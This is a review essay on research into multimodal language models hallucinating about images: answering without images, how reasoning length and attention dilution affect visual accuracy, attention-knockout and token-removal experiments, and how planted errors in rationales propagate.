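The five models that Ahmed and colleagues tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and two older open models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. How often they answered without an image depended heavily on the question:

| Subject of the questions | Answered without image | Correct without image | Correct with image |
|---|---|---|---|
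| Scanned documents | 39% | 12% | 89% |
| Text in photographs | 33% | 9% | 84% |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 75% | 61% | 74% |
| Microscope images (MicroVQA) | 86% | 57% | 60% |

The figures are averages across the models. The models often responded that they needed the image for questions about documents, but almost never for multiple-choice questions about microscopy.

These results provide little evidence about GPT-5.5 in particular, because 79% of its replies without images were empty. The replies had a tight length limit, which probably cut off many answers from other models too. On MMMU-Pro, the five models averaged only 10% with images, whereas the three models in the B-Clean experiment scored between 68% and 81%.

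Some newer benchmarks give a model far fewer clues for guessing answers without the images. *ActiveVision*, introduced in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), has 17 visual tasks with five questions each, and people answer 96% of the questions correctly on average. With no reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 solved only two of the 85 questions without the images and two with them. That would give it a mirage score of 100%, but the ratio is meaningless when a model can hardly do the task.

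### Can a mirage happen when there is an image?

A model can also be given an image that doesn't help answer the question. When Ahmed and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B blank images, it produced mirages 74% of the time. The rate was 38% with a wrong image of the same general kind, such as another X-ray, and 24% with an unrelated image. Damaged images can cause similar problems. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) reports that the medical model MedGemma still gave a diagnosis for 65% of retinal photographs at a noise level where it was expected to abstain, but for only 16% at the corresponding level of blur.

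It is much harder to tell whether a model ignores an intact image of the right subject, because its reply looks the same whether or not it used the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models. They labelled a reply given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage" if, without the image, the model said it could not answer. They then rephrased questions to find cases where replies about the same image received different labels, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal activations.

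After training on these matched cases, linear probes on the models' main internal signal were right 57–75% of the time on a separate set of replies to questions with images. The replies were split evenly between the two labels, so chance is 50%. A classifier given only the text of the replies was right 45–67% of the time. This suggests that the activations contain some information that the wording doesn't, although the margin was sometimes only one or two points. Other probes reached as much as 97%, but they used the difference between the activations with and without the image. The labels also depend on how similar the replies with and without the image are, so some of that accuracy comes from how the labels were defined.

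Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and never engages with an image. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. To see how much the text helps, they compare the probability of the correct answer *a*\* given the question *Q* with its probability given only "What is the answer?" (*Q*<sub>∅</sub>):

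$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_{\varnothing})$$

For one of the models, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question text made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable, assuming a natural logarithm. On VQA-RAD, the average was −0.41, so the question text made the correct answer less probable. Probes also worked best on VQA-RAD, which the researchers take as a sign that false images are more common there.

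A difference between benchmarks is weak evidence for two mechanisms, because the benchmarks also differ in subject and question format. The labels are also uncertain, because a model that gives the same answer with and without an X-ray may still have used the X-ray, if the image supported the likely answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their two-part account a hypothesis and propose testing it by changing the activations directly to see whether the answers change.

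## Does longer reasoning make hallucination worse?

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu et al., May 2025) compared eight models trained to reason at length with their base models, two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Every reasoning model did worse than its base model on five benchmarks of perception and hallucination. The paper's title suggests that the long reasoning is the cause.

The kind of training also mattered. On four perception benchmarks, the base models scored highest, followed by models tuned only with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Models that had first gone through supervised tuning, where a model learns to imitate written examples of reasoning, scored lowest. Liu and colleagues suspect that imitation leaves a model with rigid habits and redundant steps. In one of their examples, OpenVLThinker, which had both kinds of training, reasons at length and wrongly concludes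 that a shoe is already tied.

But a tuned model differs from its base in its weights as well as in how much it writes, so training on maths problems could weaken its visual perception even if it wrote no reasoning. The researchers did no retraining, and they describe their conclusions about training as observational. Their models also all come from a single family.

### Changing the length within one model

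To study length by itself, Liu and colleagues made the same model reason for longer or shorter. One method puts a cap on the number of reasoning tokens. Another halts the model partway and adds the word "Wait", so that it carries on. They also developed a method that acts on the model's internal vectors. It averages these vectors over long rationales and over short ones, and adds a multiple of the difference at every layer:

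$$S' = S + \alpha\,(\bar{S}_{\text{long}} - \bar{S}_{\text{short}})$$

A positive α makes the model write more, and a negative α makes it write less.

Across five models and six benchmarks, accuracy generally rose as reasoning got longer, then fell. Accuracy peaked at a longer length on maths questions than on questions meant to provoke hallucinations. "Long" is relative here, since the published curves stop at 600 tokens for reasoning questions and 300 for hallucination questions.

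Retraining can't explain the fall at long reasoning lengths, because the weights stayed the same. Length may not explain it either. Hard questions tend to get long rationales, so the difference between long and short rationales may reflect difficulty or hesitation as well as length. Pushing a model's internal vectors strongly in either direction can also do damage, which would by itself produce a rise and a fall. The other two methods gave a similar pattern, but they also disrupt how the model normally works.

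The tuned models did worse on perception questions when the rationale was left empty but its format was kept. If long reasoning had caused the gap with the base models, removing it should have narrowed the gap. But these models had probably had little practice at answering after an empty rationale, so the unfamiliar format may have hurt them.

### What does RH-AUC measure?

Because the best reasoning length differs between tasks, a test at a single length can unfairly favour one model over another. Liu and colleagues therefore built RH-Bench, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions from existing benchmarks. GPT-4o marks the open-ended perception answers from 0 to 6, and anything below 3 counts as a hallucination. Like the older benchmarks, RH-Bench scores only answers, not rationales.

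The accompanying measure, RH-AUC, combines results from several lengths. Each length gives a reasoning accuracy *R* and a perception accuracy *H*. Both are put on a scale from 0 to 1, with the lowest value at 0 and the highest at 1. The pairs are then sorted by *R*, and the score is the area under the curve that joins them:

$$\text{RH-AUC} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-2} \frac{(R_{i+1} - R_i)(H_{i+1} + H_i)}{2}$$

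Suppose a model gets 40% of reasoning questions and 60% of perception questions right with short rationales, 50% and 62% with medium ones, and 48% and 56% with long ones. On the new scale, the pairs ordered by *R* are (0, 0.67), (0.8, 0) and (1, 1), and the area is 0.37. If each model is rescaled separately, a model with perception accuracy 20 points lower at every length would also score 0.37, so the measure would reflect the shape of the trade-off but not the model's overall accuracy.

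The published RH-AUC scores for nine models run from 0.46 to 0.63. A model can be more accurate than another on both perception and reasoning questions and still score lower. ThinkLite-VL-7B got 63.3% of perception questions and 50.4% of reasoning questions right and scored 0.52, while Ocean-R1-3B got only 52.8% and 45.6% right but scored 0.53. The six models trained with reinforcement learning alone average 0.54, and the three that also had supervised tuning average 0.49. With so few models, that difference is weak evidence about the training methods.

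### Separating the training from the reasoning

A cleaner test is to run both the base model and the tuned models with and without reasoning. Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, did this on 13 benchmarks of spatial questions, such as which of two objects is closer. All eight tuned models in this comparison started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

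| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 59.7% | 62.7% |
| Vision-G1 | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| ThinkLite | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| GThinker | 62.5% | 39.4% |
| TreeVGR | 61.1% | 62.6% |
| VL-Rethinker | 61.0% | 62.2% |
| ViGoRL | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| Vision-R1 | 58.9% | 59.6% |
| R1-Onevision | 46.9% | 47.8% |

Reasoning lowered the base model's score by three points, even without retraining. Six of the eight tuned models also scored higher without reasoning, though mostly by a point or two. GThinker's score collapsed because of a formatting problem: the model could not keep to the instruction to answer directly.

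Kancheti and colleagues stress that seven of the eight tuned models, when reasoning, failed to beat the base model's direct answers, though ThinkLite and GThinker fell short by less than 0.2 points. Without reasoning, five of the tuned models scored within about half a point of the base model, so training had not visibly harmed their direct answers. R1-Onevision, by contrast, lost about 15 points whether it reasoned or not, so nearly all of its loss came from training.

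Six of the eight tuned models also scored higher than the base model when both used reasoning. The tuned models each used the reasoning prompt from their own training, which may have helped. Even so, on these tasks, training a model to reason seems to have reduced the harm from reasoning more often than it increased it.

### Is length itself to blame?

Reasoning could lower accuracy simply by putting hundreds of tokens between the picture and the answer. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on two-option spatial questions by replacing each model's rationale with neutral filler of the same length. With the filler, eight small open models scored within 2.3 points of their direct-answer accuracy. With their own reasoning instead, six did clearly worse, by 1.4 to 9.2 points, and one gained 2.5.

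The filler had to be in a separate, completed turn. When it ran straight into the answer, it made the model favour one option letter, which lowered accuracy by up to 9.3 points. Much of the loss from real reasoning also came from one artificial set of overlapping shapes. Without that set, only three models lost accuracy and one gained. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the content of short rationales causes the harm. Zhang traces much of this harm to false statements about the picture that the answer then follows. The rationales had at most 512 tokens, so the experiment does not show what happens over thousands.

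The evidence doesn't show whether longer rationales cause more errors. *MM-THEBench* (2026) reports that longer rationales contain more reasoning errors, with the strongest link in large open models and better control in Claude Opus 4.1. But difficult questions produce both long rationales and errors, so this link would appear even if length did no harm. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) varied how much of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's earlier reasoning stayed in context. Accuracy on a probe of visual re-examination fell from 74.0% with none of that reasoning to 31.0% with all of it. This shows that earlier reasoning can interfere with visual re-examination, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of its length from that of its content.

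Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to correct itself. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* found that on reasoning-heavy benchmarks, thinking models recovered from errors 2.3 to 2.7 times as often as instruct models. Whether extra length helps therefore depends on how often a model adds errors and how often it corrects them.

### Do the strongest models lose accuracy too?

In the tests by Kancheti and colleagues, reasoning changed the average scores of five OpenAI models only slightly. GPT-4o gained half a point, GPT-5 lost 0.65 and the small GPT-5-nano lost 1.2. GPT-5-mini's rationales were about a tenth as long as those of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which the researchers think may protect it. But GPT-5 models can produce hidden reasoning even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, so the visible text may be only part of their reasoning.

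Zhang tested six much newer models on 576 difficult questions about which of two overlapping shapes is in front. When the models were asked to write out their reasoning, accuracy went from 91.3% to 93.2% for GPT-6-Astra, from 96.7% to 96.9% for Gemini-4-Argon and from 85.2% to 84.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. None of the six became significantly less accurate.

Hidden reasoning complicates this comparison as well, because all six models used it on at least half of their "direct" answers. Users can turn it off completely in two of them, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Hidden reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-Max's discrimination score from 1.76 to 1.50 and raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 0.38 to 0.56, where 0 is chance. So reasoning can still hurt a recent model, but it can also help, and the effect is small.

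The models differ far more in how often they write something false. For questions each model got right when answering directly, the share where its written reasoning misidentified which shape was in front was 0.5% for Gemini-4-Argon, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 19.1% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's overall accuracy barely changed because reasoning also corrected many wrong answers.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed effects of extended thinking in Claude models. In a simulated world of rooms, doors and objects, thinking lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of perceptual errors from 2.8% to 1.1%, but raised its rate of causal errors, such as wrong predictions about which tiles a flood will cover, from 19.7% to 24.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern, with perceptual errors falling from 3.7% to 1.7% and causal errors rising from 20.1% to 25.2%. *HalluWorld*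 suggests that a longer forward simulation gives a model more opportunity to invent plausible intermediate states.

These models, however, were given text rather than images, either lists of objects or maps drawn in keyboard characters, so a "perceptual" error means misreading text. The benchmark also counts every false answer as a hallucination, including a failed prediction. It therefore can't show whether reasoning makes a model drift from what is in an image, but it does show that reasoning can make predictions worse when the model has read its input correctly.

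The rise in causal errors did not extend to the benchmark's other tasks, which also use text. On chess positions, thinking cut Sonnet 4.6's overall error rate from 39.7% to 19.8% and its causal error rate from 49% to 44%. On questions about records of computer sessions, Sonnet's accuracy rose from 79.2% without thinking to 86.2% with the most thinking, and it improved on every type of question.

### Which tasks gain and which lose?

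Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, asked 14 models without special reasoning training to answer directly and then to reason first. Of the 12 kinds of task, six showed a clear average change:

| Task | Average change with reasoning |
|---|---|
| Counting objects | −4.8% |
| Drawing a box around a described object | −4.6% |
| Questions that need general knowledge | −3.3% |
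| Science questions | +2.9% |
| Comparing several images | +4.9% |
| Maths problems | +6.1% |

In one counting example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lists seven objects and answers "7", though the picture contains nine. Once the list is complete, counting it is trivial, and more reasoning can't supply the missing objects. In a geometry problem, by contrast, most of the reasoning comes after the model has read the angles off the figure. With several images, models tend to describe each one and then reason from their descriptions instead of the pictures, which seems to help more than it hurts in this setting.

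On logic and algorithm puzzles, larger models tended to benefit from reasoning, while smaller ones often lost accuracy. These results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, tested on 150 to 250 questions per dataset, so the direction of the larger effects is more reliable than their exact size. Reasoning appears to help with maths, science and comparisons between images, but a direct answer appears better for counting and locating objects, at least from models of that generation.

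Reasoning helps with some spatial questions and hurts with others. Zhang found that reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on a benchmark about relative depth but raised it by 8.6 points on questions about which object is higher. Many small models judge depth by assuming that whatever is lower in the picture is closer. Writing out the reasoning weakens this shortcut, which helps where the shortcut misleads, but it can also make a model lose a visual cue that it had used correctly.

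A fall in accuracy doesn't always mean that a model sees less. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that, in a task about symmetrical silhouettes, thinking lowered average accuracy across 12 models but raised precision and F1. This could happen if thinking changed how readily the models answer "yes".

The largest effect appeared when Kancheti and colleagues replaced every image with a plain grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image". The base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, chose that option 76% of the time when it answered directly but only 43% of the time when it reasoned first. When asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, ViGoRL wrote that the entrance was at the bottom of the grey image and gave coordinates for it.

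Training made this worse for seven of the eight tuned models, which chose the correct option less often than the base model did with reasoning. GThinker chose it only 6% of the time. Most of these models had lost little or no accuracy on real pictures after the same training.

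## Does attention shift from the image to the text, and does the shift cause errors?

The length experiments by Liu and colleagues and others don't explain why reasoning sometimes makes a model say false things about a picture. A popular explanation is that the model attends less and less to the picture as it writes. Many measurements show that attention does shift from the picture to the text, but the evidence that this shift causes errors is much weaker.

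### How much of the decline is arithmetic?

In the attention formula, each token's share is proportional to its exponentiated score. Suppose there are *m* image tokens whose exponentiated scores average *a*, and *n* text tokens whose exponentiated scores average *b*. The image tokens contribute *ma* to the sum and the text tokens contribute *nb*, so the picture's share is

$$\text{visual attention mass} = \frac{ma}{ma + nb}$$

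Suppose an image has 576 tokens, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 4. With 50 text tokens, the image's share of attention is 576/(576 + 200), or 0.74. After 2,000 tokens of reasoning there are 2,050 text tokens, and the share is 576/(576 + 8,200), or 0.07. The scores haven't changed, so an average image token still gets a quarter of the weight of an average text token, but there are now 41 times as many text tokens. To keep the share at 0.74, the model would have to raise the average exponentiated score of the image tokens by the same factor.

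The value of 4 is only an illustration, but there is some reason to make *b* larger than *a*. *Look on Demand* (2026) reports that, when a model produced its first token, the average score of text tokens before exponentiation was about 2.5 times that of image tokens. This doesn't determine the ratio of *b* to *a*, which depends on the difference between the scores. If every image token scored 0.4 and every text token 1, *b* would be 1.8 times *a*, but with scores of 2 and 5 it would be 20 times *a*.

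*Persistent Visual Memory* (2026) uses the same reasoning to prove that the image's share of attention shrinks at least as fast as 1/*t* as the number of text tokens *t* grows. The proof assumes that the average exponentiated attention score of the text tokens never falls below some fixed level. An attention head that ignored all text except the last twenty words would break this assumption, and extra text would not reduce the image's share.

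Measurements in *Look at Where You Think* (2026) come close to the theorem's prediction. The study splits the decline in the image's share of attention into dilution, which comes from the growing number of text tokens, and affinity, which is the gap between image and text scores (log *a*/*b* in the notation above). If the image's share is small to begin with, dilution alone would halve it each time the text doubles, which is a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales. The measured slope was −1.09, so each doubling leaves the image with about 47% of its previous share instead of 50%. Nearly all of the decline therefore came from the length of the text.

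Attention to the image should decline somewhat in almost any model that writes at length, so a decline alone doesn't prove a fault. *RAVE* (2026) shows visual attention falling steadily in two Qwen instruct models while attention to the answer text grows, across the layers of both. The formula predicts this pattern even for a model that makes no mistakes.

Dilution could still do harm, because the picture contributes less to each mixture. The neutral filler in Zhang's experiment also added text tokens and did little damage. But a model may give filler much lower attention scores than its own reasoning, and filler would then dilute attention less.

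### Attention to the parts that matter

In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) measured attention both to the whole picture and to the evidence within it. They took 300 questions each from HallusionBench, MMMU-Pro and MathVista, a benchmark of maths questions with diagrams and other images. For each question, two annotators drew boxes around every region a person would need to answer it. Three thinking models, GLM-4.6V-Flash and two sizes of Qwen3-VL, answered all 900 questions.

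Raghu and Pandev recorded attention at seven points, from the first token of the reasoning to the last token of the answer. In each model they used the six adjacent layers whose attention best picked out the relevant regions in a separate set of pictures. These were the first six layers in the Qwen models and six middle layers in GLM.

Attention to the boxed regions fell for every model on every benchmark, by 53% to 91% on average (the smallest fall is 57% in the appendix). Raghu and Pandev call this "evidence collapse" and argue that it can't be a harmless redistribution of attention, because the relevant regions lose attention too. But dilution could produce the same result, because it shrinks the share of every image token, relevant or not.

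In the Qwen models, attention to the evidence fell less on average than attention to the rest of the picture. The reverse would be more worrying. For the smaller Qwen model on HallusionBench, attention to the whole picture fell by 65% and attention to the evidence by 57%, so the remaining attention was more concentrated on the evidence. GLM showed no consistent change.

*Look at Where You Think* reports that, in the heads it examined, the share of image attention that went to the evidence fell from 53% in the first quarter of the reasoning to 40% in the last quarter. Dilution can't explain this drop, because extra text shrinks the shares of all image tokens in a head by the same factor.

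Wrong answers went with lower visual attention on some benchmarks but not all. On HallusionBench, total visual attention over the course of the reasoning was 0.75 to 1.05 standard deviations lower for wrong answers than for right ones. On MMMU-Pro, the gap was 0.20 to 0.51 standard deviations. On MathVista, there was no clear overall gap. Wrong answers began with more attention to the image than right ones, but this difference disappeared as the reasoning went on.

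These gaps could be due to length, since wrong answers tend to have longer rationales, which dilute attention more. Raghu and Pandev checked this by predicting correctness from visual attention and length together. Higher visual attention was still associated with correct answers in 148 of 180 fits, so length probably isn't the whole explanation. But visual attention was the more important predictor in only 10 of 18 comparisons, and question difficulty could affect both attention and accuracy.

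Low visual attention was a warning sign mainly when the model also seemed confident, meaning it had little uncertainty about each next token. On MMMU-Pro, confident answers with low visual attention were wrong more often than other confident answers. On MathVista, no confident answers with low visual attention were wrong. A model that has read the numbers off a diagram can finish the calculation without attending to it again, which may explain the difference. The groups are tiny, though. For GLM on MMMU-Pro, a third of about six confident answers with low visual attention were wrong, against 6% of about 52 with more visual attention. A statistical model fitted to all the answers supports the pattern on MMMU-Pro for GLM and the larger Qwen model.

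Raghu and Pandev also tried to use visual attention to catch errors. Their monitor accepted the 90% of answers with the least uncertainty, then rejected the 5% of these with the least visual attention. It then loosened the uncertainty threshold until it was again accepting 90% of all answers. This veto lowered the error rate among accepted answers by up to 1.94 percentage points, but raised it by up to 1.87 points on MathVista. When they tuned the monitor on one benchmark and applied it to another, the veto helped in only 6 of 18 tests. To use it, someone would have to know in advance which questions require continued attention to the picture. Raghu and Pandev describe their attention measurements as correlational.

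### Does high attention mean that the model is using the input?

An attention head's weights must add up to one, even when no token has useful information for it. Models often put much of this spare attention on attention sinks, tokens that receive large weights without contributing useful information. *RAVE* describes a likely example in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. As attention to the image fell, the model kept attending to its default system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", which has nothing to do with the task.

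Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) found in *From Senses to Decisions* that image and video tokens can also be attention sinks. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small audio-visual model, on multiple-choice questions about people speaking in videos. At the position where the model picks its answer letter, attention to the video fell through most of the network, then jumped at layer 31 and stayed high through the last layer.

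This looks like a final check of the video. But the jump came from a small number of tokens, usually the first one of a frame, which had the same abnormally large internal values as the sinks in the system prompt. Suharitdamrong and colleagues then blocked attention to the input from layer 31 onwards:

| Blocked in the late layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.24% |
| Attention from the answer position to the video | 42.24% |
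| Attention from all text to the video | 42.31% |
| Attention from all text to the video and sound | 42.52% |

Accuracy did not fall in any of these conditions. The model did not need the video in these layers, even though its attention weights there were high.

To find out where the input does matter, the researchers used attention knockout, an experiment that blocks chosen attention links and measures how the output changes. Setting a link's score to minus infinity makes its exponentiated score zero, so the link gets no weight. Suharitdamrong and colleagues usually blocked links in seven adjacent layers at a time and moved this window through the network. At each position they recorded the relative change in the probability of the letter that the model had originally chosen:

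$$\Delta p = \frac{p_{\text{knockout}} - p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{base}}}$$

If a knockout lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, Δ*p* is −0.75, so the answer depended heavily on the blocked links. A value near zero means the model barely needed them. The researchers used only questions the model had answered correctly, so that a fall in probability would show that the knockout had hurt the model's performance.

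According to the results, the video frames exchange information with one another in the early and middle layers, and also with the sound if the question requires it. In the middle layers, information from the video and sound passes to the question tokens. In the late layers, it passes from the question tokens to the answer position. Blocking the direct links from video and sound to the answer position had almost no effect.

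The same route appeared in a larger version of the model and in a second family of models. When the researchers deleted all video and sound tokens after layer 26, accuracy on four kinds of question from the benchmark changed by less than a point. A likely reason is that each token can attend only to earlier ones, and the question comes after the video. When a prompt contained several separate images and sound clips, the information also collected in tokens near the end, such as the letters of the answer options.

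The amount of attention a model gives the input at the answer position is therefore not evidence of whether it has used the input.

But these experiments cover only single-letter answers. The model wrote no rationale, so it had no growing text or false statements of its own that could dilute its attention or mislead it. After 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer may depend more on the rationale than on the question, and the rationale can contain errors that the question does not.

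### What happens if the picture disappears partway through?

Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tested eight open models that explain their answers, ranging from 2 to 38 billion parameters. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, while attention to the generated text kept rising. The same was true when they looked only at the attention head with the highest visual attention at each step.

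The researchers then removed all image tokens from the model's memory at a chosen point, so that nothing it wrote afterwards could attend to them. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-32B:

| Benchmark | Image kept | Removed at token 50 | Removed at token 100 | Removed at token 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista (logic puzzles) | 51.6% | 27.9% | 35.5% | 46.0% |
| WeMath (maths) | 74.3% | 67.6% | 70.3% | 73.6% |
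| MMStar (mixed questions) | 62.3% | 56.9% | 60.8% | 61.1% |
| HallusionBench | 75.7% | 74.2% | 75.5% | 75.6% |

Removing the image at token 50 cut the model's accuracy on LogicVista by almost half. The model could still use the question's tokens and any information they held from the image. That information was therefore not enough for these puzzles, and the model needed direct access to the image while it reasoned.

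Removing the image at token 200 lowered most of the models' performance only slightly on most benchmarks. Sammani and Deligiannis conclude that reasoning doesn't require continuous access to the image. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because many answers had already ended by then and couldn't be affected. The prompts asked for a brief explanation, and on HallusionBench Qwen3-VL-4B wrote only 109 tokens on average.

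LogicVista is a better test, because more than a third of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers on it ran past token 200. Removing the image at token 200 still lowered its score by 5.6 points. The smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, also wrote many long answers on LogicVista but lost only 1.6 points, so models differ in how much they rely on the image, even on the same puzzles.

The experiment also can't show whether more attention to the image would have helped. If removing the image doesn't change accuracy, the model may already have extracted everything it needed, or it may have been making too little use of an image that could have corrected a mistake. Lv and colleagues found that suitable prompts make models attend to the image again, which suggests that the second explanation is a real possibility.

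In a second experiment, Sammani and Deligiannis removed the image tokens from the model's last layers throughout the answer. For Qwen3-VL-32B on WeMath, removing them from the last five or ten layers made almost no difference, but removing them from the last fifteen lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 53.9%. This fits Suharitdamrong and colleagues' finding that the final layers don't need the input directly, and extends it to answers with some written reasoning.

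### Do errors change when attention changes?

The best evidence that attention can affect hallucination comes from experiments that change attention. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, raised and lowered attention weights while a model described pictures. Captions contained fewer hallucinations, as measured by CHAIR, when the image tokens had more weight, and more hallucinations when the text did. The picture and the instruction stayed the same, so these results are evidence of a causal effect.

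However, raising visual attention also shortened the captions, and raising text attention lengthened them, so some of the improvement on CHAIR may have come from the captions mentioning fewer objects.

The researchers' full method, called Owl, shortened captions less. It adjusts attention to both image and text, and compares a version of the model that favours the image with one that favours the text. In LLaVA-1.5, Owl lowered the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated from 16.4% to 8.1%, while shortening captions by only 9%. Shorter captions are unlikely to explain such a large drop. But because Owl does more than raise visual attention, it's unclear how much of the drop came from that change alone. The reported figures are also the best of 20 runs, and the models date from 2023.

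The Owl study also found that hallucinated words tend to have a low ratio of visual to textual attention, which is the average weight of an image token divided by the average weight of a text token. Within a single head, this ratio is *a*/*b* from the derivation above, so it doesn't fall just because the text gets longer. That makes it a better warning sign than a fall in the image's total share of attention.

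Much of the same research group reached a different conclusion a few months later. In *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 faithful and 1,000 hallucinated samples from LLaVA-1.5. They found no significant drop in total visual attention, averaged over all layers and heads, in the hallucinated samples, either at the latest text position or across the last 32 positions. A general lack of attention to the image therefore can't account for these hallucinations.

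The two groups did differ in how much certain heads attended to the system prompt. A score that combined all heads, weighted by how well each one separated the groups, was higher for the hallucinated sample in 82% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The researchers believe that these heads stop drawing on the image and pass on language priors instead. But they calculated the weights from the same samples they scored, so the 82% is probably too high. The system prompt also tends to contain attention sinks, so a head that attends to it may be contributing very little rather than pushing the model towards a likely word.

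Yu and colleagues then suppressed the heads they considered risky during generation. This improved results on POPE more than suppressing randomly chosen heads, so the choice of heads matters. In their examples, some of the attention that had gone to the system prompt moved to the image or to other text. The improvement could therefore still come partly from greater visual attention in those heads.

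The two studies' results can be reconciled, because an average over every layer and head can hide a drop in the few that matter. The Owl study calculated its ratio separately for each layer, and specifically for hallucinated words. When a model hallucinates, its visual attention may be normal overall but too low in particular heads as it writes the false word.

In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) looked for such a drop in attention to the image in diffusion models. A diffusion model starts with an answer that is all blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order. The blanks are there from the start, so the sequence doesn't grow and attention isn't diluted in the usual way. In the model LaViDa-LLaDA, the average attention to an image token was 0.0005 for both hallucinated and correct words. Attention was also spread almost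 equally widely over the image, with an entropy of 4.41 for hallucinated words and 4.40 for correct ones.

Atabuzzaman and Thomas caution that this doesn't rule out a failure to use the image, since an average over the whole image may miss a change in one small region. They also checked only three layers, and rounded so coarsely that true averages of 0.00046 and 0.00054 would both appear as 0.0005. A word's timing was more informative than its attention. Across two models, hallucinated objects appeared 22 to 26 steps later than correct ones, out of 128 steps, and with lower confidence.

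### What would separate cause from symptom?

Low visual attention and errors can occur together without one causing the other. A hard question may lead to both a wrong answer and a long rationale, which dilutes attention to the image. A model that settles on an answer too early may stop attending to the image because the rest of its text doesn't depend on it. Or a false statement may come first, and later steps may then attend to that statement instead of the image.

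To tell these apart, researchers could stop a model just before it makes a false statement about a picture. They would keep the picture, the question and the text so far unchanged, and increase attention only to the part of the picture that the statement describes. If the model then wrote a true statement more often than after an equal increase to an irrelevant part, low attention was at least part of the cause. Lowering attention to the relevant part just before a true statement should likewise produce errors. The researchers would also have to check that the model made as many claims as before, since it could make fewer errors just by making fewer claims.

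Raghu and Pandev propose a related method called activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the answer. This method could show whether preserving the picture's influence during reasoning makes answers more accurate.

*Look at Where You Think* includes a direct test of dilution. At every step, the researchers raised the scores of the image tokens in four heads by

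$$\beta \log\left(\frac{n_{\text{text}}}{n_0}\right)$$

where *n*<sub>text</sub> is the current number of text tokens and *n*<sub>0</sub> the number at the end of the prompt. With β = 1, this exactly cancels the effect of the added text. If the text grows from 50 to 2,050 tokens, it multiplies the exponentiated score of each image token by 41, the factor needed in the example with 576 image tokens.

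Accuracy stayed at the level of the unmodified model. It should have risen if dilution in these heads had been causing many wrong answers. However, the other heads remained diluted, and accuracy doesn't measure whether the rationales contained fewer false statements about the picture.

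## Where in a chain of reasoning does invented evidence appear?

Suppose a photograph shows three chairs at a table, two of them occupied, and someone asks a model how many more people can sit down. The rationale might run like this:

1. There are four chairs at the table.
2. Two people are sitting down.
3. Four minus two is two, so two chairs are free.
4. Let me check: 4 − 2 = 2. That is correct.

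The error appears in the first step. Only one chair is free, so the conclusion in the third step is false, although the subtraction is right. The check tests only the arithmetic, not the number of chairs. Every later step has both the words "four chairs" and the picture as input, so the model could detect the conflict at any point. To find out how often models do this, researchers have planted errors in the models' reasoning.

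### What happens after a false statement?

*Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 100 short videos, with questions about what people could do or would do next. The researchers took correct reasoning about each video, changed one detail in the first, second or third step, and had the models continue from there. From several wrong details, they chose the one to which the tested model assigned the highest probability, which makes this a hard test.

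The models explicitly corrected the error in at most 7% of cases. When the error was a wrong object in the first step, 76% to 92% of the continuations adopted it. Most of the other continuations reached an answer that fitted the video without mentioning the conflict. Zhu and colleagues call the tendency to continue from false text "textual inertia".

Models sometimes answered correctly even after adopting an error. When the first step contained a wrong attribute, such as a false colour, Keye-1.5-8B adopted the error in 72% of cases but still answered 70% of the questions correctly. It therefore accepted the false detail and still gave the right answer in at least 42% of cases.

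Early errors generally did more harm. When the error was a wrong object, LongVILA-7B's accuracy was 41% if the error came in the first step and 71% if it came in the third. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the correct text that has built up by the third step. A simpler explanation is that fewer steps follow a late error, and the earlier steps may have almost settled the answer.

Telling the models to focus on visual details barely helped. The researchers then let Qwen2.5-VL-7B view selected frames again and add a short summary of the corrected facts. It explicitly corrected wrong objects in the first step 31% of the time, up from 0%, and its accuracy rose from 28% to 36%. When it could reread only its own text, the correction rate was again 0%.

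### Do errors in the rationale cause errors in the answer?

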